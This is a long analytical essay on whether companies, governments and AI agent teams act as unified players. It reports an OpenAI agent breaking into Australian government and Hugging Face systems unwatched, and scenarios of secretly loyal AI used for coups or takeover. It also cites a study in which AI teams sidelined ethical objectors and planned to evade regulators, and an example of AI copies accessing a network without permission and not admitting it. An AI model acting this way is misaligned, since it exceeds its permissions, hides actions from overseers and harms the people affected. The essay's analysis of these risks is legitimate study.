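For up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI seems not to have known it had anything to report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says OpenAI learned of the breach in August, during a review that followed its agents' attack on the technology company Hugging Face. People at OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before anyone wrote to Australia.

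Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He explained the delay by saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also explained why the news went to an inbox rather than a minister. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and "wanted to contact the technical counterparts".

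Both explanations are plausible, but Kwon had good reason to offer them, since most people forgive a muddle more readily than a cover-up. The documents come from the Australian side and don't show what OpenAI's managers said among themselves in August. Someone senior may have chosen to wait. To rule that out, the inquiry would need to know who saw the security team's report and when.

"The government" is no more precise than "OpenAI" in this story. OpenAI emailed a government agency on 10 September, but the email sat unread in the agency's inbox. The national AI Safety Institute heard nine days later, after an official in the minister's office had asked whether anyone had contacted the institute.

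The breach also shows that a company can be able to stop a system and still fail to do so. OpenAI's engineers could presumably have shut the agent down at any time, but nobody was watching for what it did. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. When another agent broke into a New South Wales government system, he said, OpenAI alerted the state within 48 hours. The new alarm, fear of another scandal, or both could explain the quicker response.

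None of this clears the company, because someone there chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards and with access to other people's websites. Whoever made that choice may deserve blame for the break-in even if they didn't plan it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American military began with a much clearer decision. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic sold Claude for national security work, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

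Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for compelling industry, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week*. The government instead excluded Anthropic. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth called the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated it one on 3 March under two laws, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

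Anthropic challenged the two uses of the label in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favour on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she found the government had punished the company for criticising it in public. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law.

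The appeals judges held that the law before them did not require a bad motive, though they did not dispute Lin's view that the law in her case did. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their statement that the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Like the rule that an employer must pay for a driver's carelessness, this approach lets a court avoid asking what the company as a whole intends.

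The judges still had to predict what Anthropic might do, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to block work that its contract allowed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence for that fear. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

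These two events may have had different causes. Claude's refusal could have come from general training that nobody had designed with those researchers in mind, while people at Anthropic must have decided to object to the operation. The department could fear deliberate interference only by assuming that the people who interpret contracts would also direct the training to get their way. That assumption isn't far-fetched in a company with a small leadership, and Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude. But Lin found that the department had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if given the chance.

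On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

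Each side could block the other, but neither could get what it wanted. Amodei could refuse the new terms, and Hegseth could stop buying. Even Lin's ruling did not require the military to keep using Claude. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that the military still planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

A company can write a rule about how its systems are used without being able to enforce it. *Comprehension Decay Went Live This Week* also quotes a Pentagon worker who told Bloomberg that Anthropic would never know every detail of how the military used its AI in classified operations. Anthropic could forbid a use in its contract and still not find out that someone had tried it.

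### From a governing board to a world government

People who expect one AI project to become extremely powerful have the most reason to care how a company's internal divisions affect control of its systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, sets out how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

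If developers could make such an AI behave as they intend, the project would have to decide which constitution the AI should follow. The most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the last word, including the right to change the constitution and settle cases it leaves unclear. The project would therefore control how its AGI behaves, along with the later systems it builds.

AGI might then improve AI so quickly that the project soon had systems far beyond anyone else's. The project might use them to automate most of the economy, disarm other armies and prevent rivals from catching up. It could still hand power back, but "that would be the project's choice". Forethought claims only that nobody can rule out this scenario on present evidence.

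Some of these steps don't require a united project. A committee can adopt a constitution even if its members agree on nothing else, as coalitions often do. A large technical lead also doesn't require the researchers to share a goal, as long as they keep working.

The argument first depends on the organisation being unified when it moves from the board's authority to the project's control of the AI. The board has to know what its staff are training, and the staff have to carry out its wishes. OpenAI's board formally had the final say in 2023, but most of its members were gone within days. The Medicare breach was a different kind of failure, because an agent did something no one had approved even though nobody had defied the board. Forethought excludes failures of that kind by assuming that the AI behaves as intended.

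Somebody also has to make the final choice. Suppose the board votes to share the technology with other countries, but the engineers who hold the weights refuse to release them and the chief executive sides with the engineers. "The project's choice" would then be the outcome of that dispute.

Forethought allows for much of this. It considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the government of the company's home country has far more force and could take the company over. It also warns that once AGI existed, a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. That weakens the claim that the board would be in charge, but it doesn't weaken the fear of concentrated power, since one person who had taken control of the project could be more dangerous than a board in full control of it.

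Anthropic also doesn't fit Forethought's claim that power at a private company would essentially rest with its largest shareholders if the chief executive did not seize it. Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion when Anthropic's shares went on sale, but their stock carries no ordinary votes, and the founders' controlling share has no financial value. Power would still rest with a very small part of society, though a different part.

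Forethought's preferred alternative, a project that several democracies run together, relies partly on its members being able to disagree, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought also expects the coalition to have more force than any single country, but it could use that combined force only while its members agreed to. The disagreements that would guard against autocracy could also make the project slower to act as a world government.

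### When a few people really do decide

Readers who followed the quarrels at OpenAI may underestimate how much a few people can decide. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of Anthropic's seven co-founders can direct the share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Two of the co-founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. So some of the people who can outvote the public shareholders also give orders to the staff who train Claude.

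Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and thinks that, with the employees' support, they could overrule the trust. If so, "Anthropic decided" may often be good shorthand for a decision by a few people who have worked together for years. The dispute with the Pentagon fits this view, since someone who treated Anthropic as one agent that would keep its two restrictions, even if that did it serious harm, would have predicted its behaviour correctly.

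The founders' power depends on their agreeing with one another. Suppose three of them support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. Because no four agree, the special share's votes, by Lichtenberg's account, divide in the same proportions as the votes of the ordinary voting shares. If 60% of the ordinary votes favour the proposal, it passes with 60% of the total, and the public shareholders may have decided the outcome. The special share also disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

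The trust is another limit. According to The Tech Portal, the trust's share of the board is four of the seven seats, enough to outvote the other three directors if all four agree. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a two-member committee on safety and risk. These rules don't show what would happen if the trust's directors tried to remove Amodei. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff decided the outcome by threatening to leave unless he was reinstated.

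On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Mowshowitz, however, read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not slow AI development on its own. A promise from Amodei is better evidence than one from a press officer because he can give many of the necessary orders himself, but its reliability still depends on his willingness to keep it and the directors' readiness to hold him to it.

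A small group of leaders can give a company a single point of control, and perhaps a single goal, but they can't ensure that everyone in it knows the same things or that every act follows from a plan. Even if four people had made every important decision at OpenAI in June 2026, they couldn't have stopped an agent that was reading Australian files, because nobody had told them it was there.

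## Countries as single players in AI development

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. People who believe this often add that China wants AGI and may get it first. Both claims treat a country as one person, just as the phrase "the bank wants" treats a bank as one. If Jervis's Hypothesis 9 is right, leaders on each side will also overestimate how far the other side follows a single plan.

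### A race with two players

In the simplest model of the race, each country chooses whether to race or to hold back, for example by delaying its most powerful systems until it has tested them properly. The better choice depends on how each country ranks the possible outcomes. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American officials implicitly assume a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma, when a different game, the Stag Hunt, would be closer to the truth. The table gives invented scores for one country in each game, where 4 is the best.

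| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so it should always race. In the Stag Hunt, each country does best by matching the other. If *p* is the probability that the other holds back, holding back scores an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing scores an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A country should hold back if *p* is more than one half.

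Both games assume that each country has one ranking of outcomes, one decision-maker and control over its companies. Suppose that in the Stag Hunt, Chinese leaders sincerely promise to hold back, but there is only a 40% chance that their companies will obey. Holding back is then worth 2.2 to the United States and racing 2.4, so the Americans should race even if they trust the leaders completely. If that chance were 80%, holding back would be worth 3.4 and racing 2.8. Another summit between presidents would not change the American decision to race, but inspectors in the companies' data centres might.

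A country's officials may also disagree about which outcome they prefer. Suppose some Chinese officials want to race, others would rather hold back, and visible American restraint would help the second group win the argument. If American restraint raised the chance of Chinese restraint from 20% to 80%, the United States would have an expected payoff of 2.6 from holding back and only 2.4 from racing, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This result doesn't depend on a division, because a united government could also answer restraint with restraint. But if Chinese officials are divided, the Americans need to know which of them they are trying to help.

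Treating a country as a single decision-maker matters most when countries make promises. If a president offers to sell China chips in exchange for restraint but the legislature can block the sale, Chinese leaders should offer less restraint in return.

### Who promoted the race, and why

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American side of the story to 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition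 would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

People used the same story to argue for different policies. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used it to call for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, said the bill would let China take the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and called chips the most important ingredient. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies accepted that there was a contest, but they disagreed about whether to sell AI chips to China.

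Politicians were divided too. Officials under President Biden came to fear that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China down. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. "America is racing" therefore described two policies with different goals, and selling chips to China could count as a setback under Biden's policy but as progress under Trump's.

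These motives don't make the story false. Transformer accepts that some of the story's promoters sincerely believe it. The story's critics also have interests. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy.

### What different parts of China pursue

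In 1988 Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the best-known account of divisions inside the Chinese state. According to Brødsgaard, they coined the term *fragmented authoritarianism* for a system that combines a strong party-state with forces that divide it. The Communist Party is officially central to every area of government, but *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (Japan Forum on International Relations, 2021) explains that in this model authority within the bureaucracy is decentralised. *Chinese Politics as Fragmented Authoritarianism* says that David Lampton had emphasised bargaining at every level of making and carrying out policy, while Lieberthal and Oksenberg described the institutions in which officials bargain.

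The Diplomat's *The Power* (2023) describes how leaders in Yunnan province wanted a pipeline to Myanmar, which would bring them investment. They promoted the idea of a "Malacca Dilemma", in which an American blockade of the Malacca Strait would paralyse China's economy, and recruited professors, military leaders and the state oil company to repeat it. President Hu Jintao adopted the idea in 2003, and the pipeline later became a major project under Xi Jinping. A foreign analyst who heard only Hu could have mistaken a province's lobbying for the start of a national strategy.

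Xi has since removed the limits on his time in office and filled the Party's top committee with his allies. *Beyond Fragmentation*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that the older model no longer fits Chinese foreign policy under him and proposes "flexible authoritarianism" instead. The Diplomat, by contrast, argues that Xi still needs the bureaucracy to carry out his decisions, and that state companies often put their own interests first. Both could be right, since a leader may choose a policy alone and still depend on other people's routines to carry it out.

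The strongest case that China has a single purpose in AI comes from Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. It quotes Xi, who in April 2025 told the Politburo, a committee of the Party's leaders, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. But Xi wanted both research advances and wide use of AI, and Jamestown calls the speech only a tacit endorsement of AGI.

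China's economic planners are less dramatic. The National Development and Reform Commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits China only to exploring ways of developing general AI. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Transformer finds no reference to AGI in it, but Jamestown interprets the plan's promotion of AI agents and large general-purpose models as making AGI a national goal.

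Local governments have their own reasons to take part. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed an institute for general AI in 2020. Inner Mongolia, a centre for data storage, held a general AI competition in 2023. Anhui held another, and offered public money to some winning projects if they settled in the province. Anhui's leaders may want general AI, but that condition would also suit leaders who want local jobs. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes another local programme, which exposes AI to real-world problems as a route to general AI. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking the demand or the electricity supply. The new Five-Year Plan is meant to give central planners more control over where such centres go.

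Companies differ even more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that the industry talks less about AGI than about efficient models, wide adoption and robots, though the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions. Graylin reports that MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, while Z.AI earns over 60% from systems that run on customers' premises. Alibaba released its models free to attract cloud computing customers, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to attract developers. An outsider who saw only the releases could easily conclude that someone had told the companies to make them.

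Jamestown combines many of these acts into "a single, state-directed project". It treats Shanghai's AGI programme and Xi's speech, both from April 2025, as evidence that together shows the Party now thought AGI was attainable. It also presents an investment firm's recruitment of a professor as private money following Party priorities. China has so many governments and companies that an analyst can find plenty of acts that fit such a story, just as the columnist did when she picked three of the bank's ten acts.

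Shared vocabulary is weak evidence too. Local leaders would use the Party's words whether they were following its orders or seeking its money, as Yunnan was. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Jamestown presents the city of Beijing's 2023 measures as the first systematic local policy to make AGI an achievable goal. Kyle Chan, who also wrote the Brookings article, finds in his newsletter High Capacity that the same measures hardly differ from ordinary AI policy.

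### Not united, or united behind something else

Critics of the sentence "China wants AGI" often conflate the objection that China has no single aim with the objection that its single aim is something other than AGI.

| | AGI is the aim | Something else is the aim |
|---|---|---|
| China is united | The Party directs companies and provinces towards AGI | The Party directs them towards economic growth and independence from foreign technology |
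| China is divided | Some companies and institutes pursue AGI, and others don't | Each part pursues its own revenue, investment or promotion |

In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke mainly make the second objection. They argue that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI, because its plans for AI centre on its long-term development goals. They still describe a country with a strategy. Graylin makes both objections. He writes that China hunts "the hares", meaning practical uses of AI, while America chases the stag of superintelligence, and later that Chinese AI is not a monolith. If it is not a monolith, some AI developers in China may be pursuing superintelligence too.

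In a negotiation, it matters whether Chinese leaders control their companies. Leaders who care little about AGI could agree to limit it without giving up much, but their agreement would be much less useful if they couldn't control DeepSeek. The evidence suggests that the leaders' aims are growth and adoption, but there is less of it than the number of articles suggests, because the same people wrote several of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the paper behind much of Transformer's article.

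A third possibility is that Chinese officials and scientists want AGI but expect to reach it by another route. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes a national move towards systems that learn by interacting with their surroundings through a body. Chinese governments could therefore spend less than American companies on giant language models and still be pursuing AGI.

### Who decided American chip policy

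In the United States, the White House, the Commerce Department, Congress, the states and the companies can have conflicting aims on AI. States can regulate AI companies even when federal officials want them to move quickly, which is why some lobbyists who invoked China supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The federal government controls chip exports, so the single-player model should fit them better. The main decisions since 2022 were as follows.

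| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration | Restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them |
| January 2025 | Commerce Department under Biden | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider limit on access abroad to American technology |
| Late 2025 | Congress | Dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on chips |
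| By early 2026 | President Trump | Allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce Department | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| 3 December 2026 | Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee | Agreed to put three chip bills in the annual defence bill |

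Anyone who assumed that America's single aim was to keep chips from China would have expected the first decision and the November rule, but not the H200 sales. The November rule would have surprised anyone who assumed the aim was to sell as many chips as possible. A change of president explains part of the pattern, but Trump was president for all the decisions from late 2025 onwards.

Commerce issued the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A Chinese official might conclude that the rule was part of a plan to give Trump extra leverage at the meeting. But the rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting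 chips to China. Nvidia soon reinstated him.

The departments were also quarrelling. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had said that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it". According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule said it had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. None of this shows the timing was accidental, because Trump could have approved the date for the reason the Chinese official suspects.

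Congress has tried to gain more control over exports of advanced AI chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the Commerce Department can allow or block these exports without asking Congress. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), the House version of the AI Overwatch Act would require at least 30 days' notice of certain licences, so that Congress could block them by joint resolution. The President could veto such a resolution, so Congress would normally need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a sale he wanted. Even under the Act, a Chinese leader would usually be right to treat the President as the decision-maker on licences.

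The other two bills would require chipmakers to track where their chips go and would press American allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment. The White House supported Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A year later, the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act but did not endorse any of the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill when Scott gave his approval.

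### What a simple model gets right

The chips are also good evidence that the Chinese government can direct companies when it chooses. After Trump allowed H200 sales, Beijing limited imports to protect China's chip industry, even though Chinese AI companies were short of computing power. Graylin reports that companies needed official approval to buy the chips, and that remarks by Lutnick in early 2026 suggested Nvidia had not sold any. The government has also pushed leading AI companies to make their models run well on Chinese chips before release.

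But a government that put AGI first would probably have let its companies buy the chips. Jamestown could answer that China needs its own chips to build an AGI that foreigners can't cut off. That is possible, but if the goal of AGI fits both buying the chips and refusing them, it can't be used to predict which China will do. Transformer also points out that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably need. A model of China as one player that wants growth and technological independence fits both facts better, though analysts chose those goals after seeing the evidence. Its success would be evidence against the claim that China puts AGI first, but China could still be treated as one player.

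A crisis could make each country more united. If one of them seemed close to AGI, its leaders might take over a company or put its computers under military control, and Hegseth had already threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic in a much smaller dispute. Allison's models suggest limits to this. Kennedy took personal charge in 1962 but still had to choose among options the Air Force had prepared. Leaders also have to know there is something to take over, and according to Graylin, neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025.

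Arbel and Tokson warn that believing in an AI race can create one. Each government sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more in response, which seems to confirm the other's fears. They also object that AI has no finishing line, a criticism that would apply even if each country acted as a single agent.

### Strategy with two players

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI might change the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes considers four "lenses", or interpretations of whether China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that its approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

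The mess largely disappears when he turns to strategy. He sets out four phases, and the players in each are states: both pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it. This is reasonable when asking whether an American lead would alarm China's leaders, because they would have to respond on behalf of the whole country. It works less well for his recommendation that American officials rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. If a private company were close to AGI and the Party's leaders didn't know, American officials would be threatening people who knew of no project to stop.

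Stokes allows for some of this difficulty. He says the phases may blur if nobody can observe AGI's arrival, and he doesn't assume that a state with AGI could turn it into power. He also lists losing control of AI as one way that AI could affect the rivalry.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, gives companies a larger role. In it, Miles Brundage argues that competition leads companies as well as countries to cut corners on safety. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards for telling military systems from civilian ones. They think companies would join for commercial reasons, such as access to profitable markets. If they are right, a government could keep an agreement without complete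 control over its companies, provided it made staying in the cartel worth more to them than leaving.

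## Whether AI could make organisations act as one

Organisations are divided largely because they consist of people, who misread instructions, bargain over them and sometimes refuse to carry them out. A leader who could replace most of those people with obedient AI systems might run an organisation that really did act as one. Outsiders who assumed it had a single purpose would then be right more often.

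### Replacing the people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) apply this idea to the overthrow of governments in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought. They point out that nobody can seize a country alone. A general who attempts a coup needs soldiers to occupy the capital and officials to keep the ministries running, and he fails if enough of them stay at home. Once AI systems can do this work as well as people, he no longer needs the support of the soldiers and officials.

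They describe three ways this could lead to a coup. A head of government or a general could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to them, so that military robots pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few officials or executives could keep to themselves an AI system far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

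The first of these depends most directly on making an organisation more united. OpenAI's board gave way in November 2023 because most of the staff threatened to leave. If AI systems had been doing their jobs, the threat would have put little pressure on the board, and the outcome would have depended on whether the board or Sam Altman could give the systems orders.

A leader with AI staff might also lose less of the information that passes up and down the organisation. If each of five layers of management passes on 80% of the important information it receives, only about a third gets through (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An AI system could read the original files and report directly to the leader.

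Copies of one AI model may also be more alike than soldiers are. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If ten copies of a model take their place and always decide alike, that chance is 90%. But similarity can lower the leader's chances too. If each officer has only a 10% chance of obeying and the plan needs just one of them, the chance that at least one obeys is about 65%. With ten copies that always decide alike, that chance is only 10%.

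One objection is that the general would first have to replace his soldiers with AI, and while he was doing so, legislators, other officers and the engineers installing the systems could still stop him. This is a real obstacle to a sudden takeover. But if an army replaced people gradually, to save money or keep up with a rival, there might never be an obvious moment to object.

The systems might also refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to set and enforce rules against such misuse and to check their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. In effect, they want to give AI systems some of the independence that now makes it hard for a leader to misuse an army.

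Or the systems might obey the general for a while and then pursue their own aims. He would have removed the people who could have kept watch on them, so a coup meant to give him complete control could leave him with very little, even if his organisation then acted as one.

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument that one could happen rests on history and on reasoning about what future systems could do. But researchers can already examine one of its assumptions. The general's plan works best if many AI agents with the same training behave like a single agent after dividing up the work.

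### A consultancy staffed by AI agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with teams of agents that share the work, using the same model and the same 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy advising a business. The researchers based each task on a case in which an American federal agency had acted against companies, so the most profitable advice was often harmful. The team had managers, specialists and interns, who emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its own proposal.

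The other two tasks involved programming. In one, agents built a system to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more readers. In the other, they built a system to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The researchers scored each result from 0 to 1 on how well it served the business and on how ethical it was. For the programming tasks, the ethics score depended on the share of false articles recommended or of sepsis cases missed. For the consultancy, another AI model rated how closely the proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

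On average, the teams scored higher than the single agents for business and lower for ethics. In an example from Shen and colleagues' shorter account on Anthropic's website, a regional bank asked for ways to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in poor districts and offering them loans that would refinance automatically, with plans to minimise attention from regulators. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

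Single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out all the refusals, 78% of the ethics gap in the consultancy remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them 0.38 on average against 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

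The researchers read the agents' messages to find out why. Managers had split each task into parts, and an agent working on financial projections or searching the web usually dealt with its own part and ignored the ethics of the whole. Agents with broader roles sometimes raised objections by email. Other agents ignored the objections, then left the objectors out of the conversation. In one programming run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise false news, although it had written a more balanced program.

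Although these agents had the same training and, in most runs, a common task, they did not share knowledge well. Dividing the work among them was enough to make them miss some of what a single agent would have considered. This weakens the claim that AI staff would pass information through an organisation without loss.

The study better supports the claim that leaders would face fewer refusals. When some agents refused to help with a proposal, the others carried on without them. The team behaved rather like a group under polyarchy, in which any member can approve a project alone. This can happen only if copies of the same model respond differently, and giving them different roles seems to have been enough.

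Shen and colleagues also varied the consultancy's structure in 90 ways. Whether the agents worked in a hierarchy or as equals made little difference, but their instructions mattered more. The teams with the best combinations of profit and ethics were often those in which either all the agents or none of them had been told to ignore ethics. A leader who gives all the agents the same instructions may therefore get a more effective organisation, though not necessarily a more ethical one.

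The results depended heavily on the model. The table shows the average difference in score between teams and single agents for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5. A negative number means the team scored lower.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
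| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. Two OpenAI models showed little or no consistent gap, although one struggled to send emails in the right format. So dividing a task among AI agents doesn't always change the result, and better training may prevent it from doing so. An agent that drops an ethical rule when it receives only part of a task might drop a leader's instruction in the same way, but the study tested only ethical rules.

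### Eighteen copies of one model

It is also unclear how many agents such a team contains. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a man who lets Claude improve his home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' AI systems and send cheap systems to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap systems no longer exist, and none of the others admits approving the connection.

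The original Claude and its copies might count as one agent because they had the same weights, or as 18 because each had its own task and memory. Shared weights give copies similar habits and abilities, but not access to what other copies learn while working. Copies can also get in each other's way when each is trying to finish its own task.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two reasons for counting AI systems. *Thin* identity connects an AI system's act to a person, such as the user or developer who should have prevented it. *Thick* identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own consistent goals. They think the law will need thick identity because the people in charge often can't foresee or supervise everything an AI agent does. A penalty might deter an AI system by taking away something it needs for its goals, but only if the penalty falls on the right system.

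The proposed solution is a new kind of company called an *A-corp*, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could own money and computing power, make contracts and appear in court. Each official act would need a digital certificate, so that anyone could trace it to the A-corp and its owners. The AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would tend to act consistently.

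On this argument, unity could come from incentives over time rather than from copies sharing weights. But human firms remain divided even though they also own property, lose money when managers work against each other, and can go out of business. Competition may remove the worst-run A-corps and still leave plenty of disagreement in the rest. Arbel and colleagues accept that lower-level systems might not share the managers' goals, though they expect those systems to have less power. A divided A-corp could still be useful for assigning liability, as a divided human company is.

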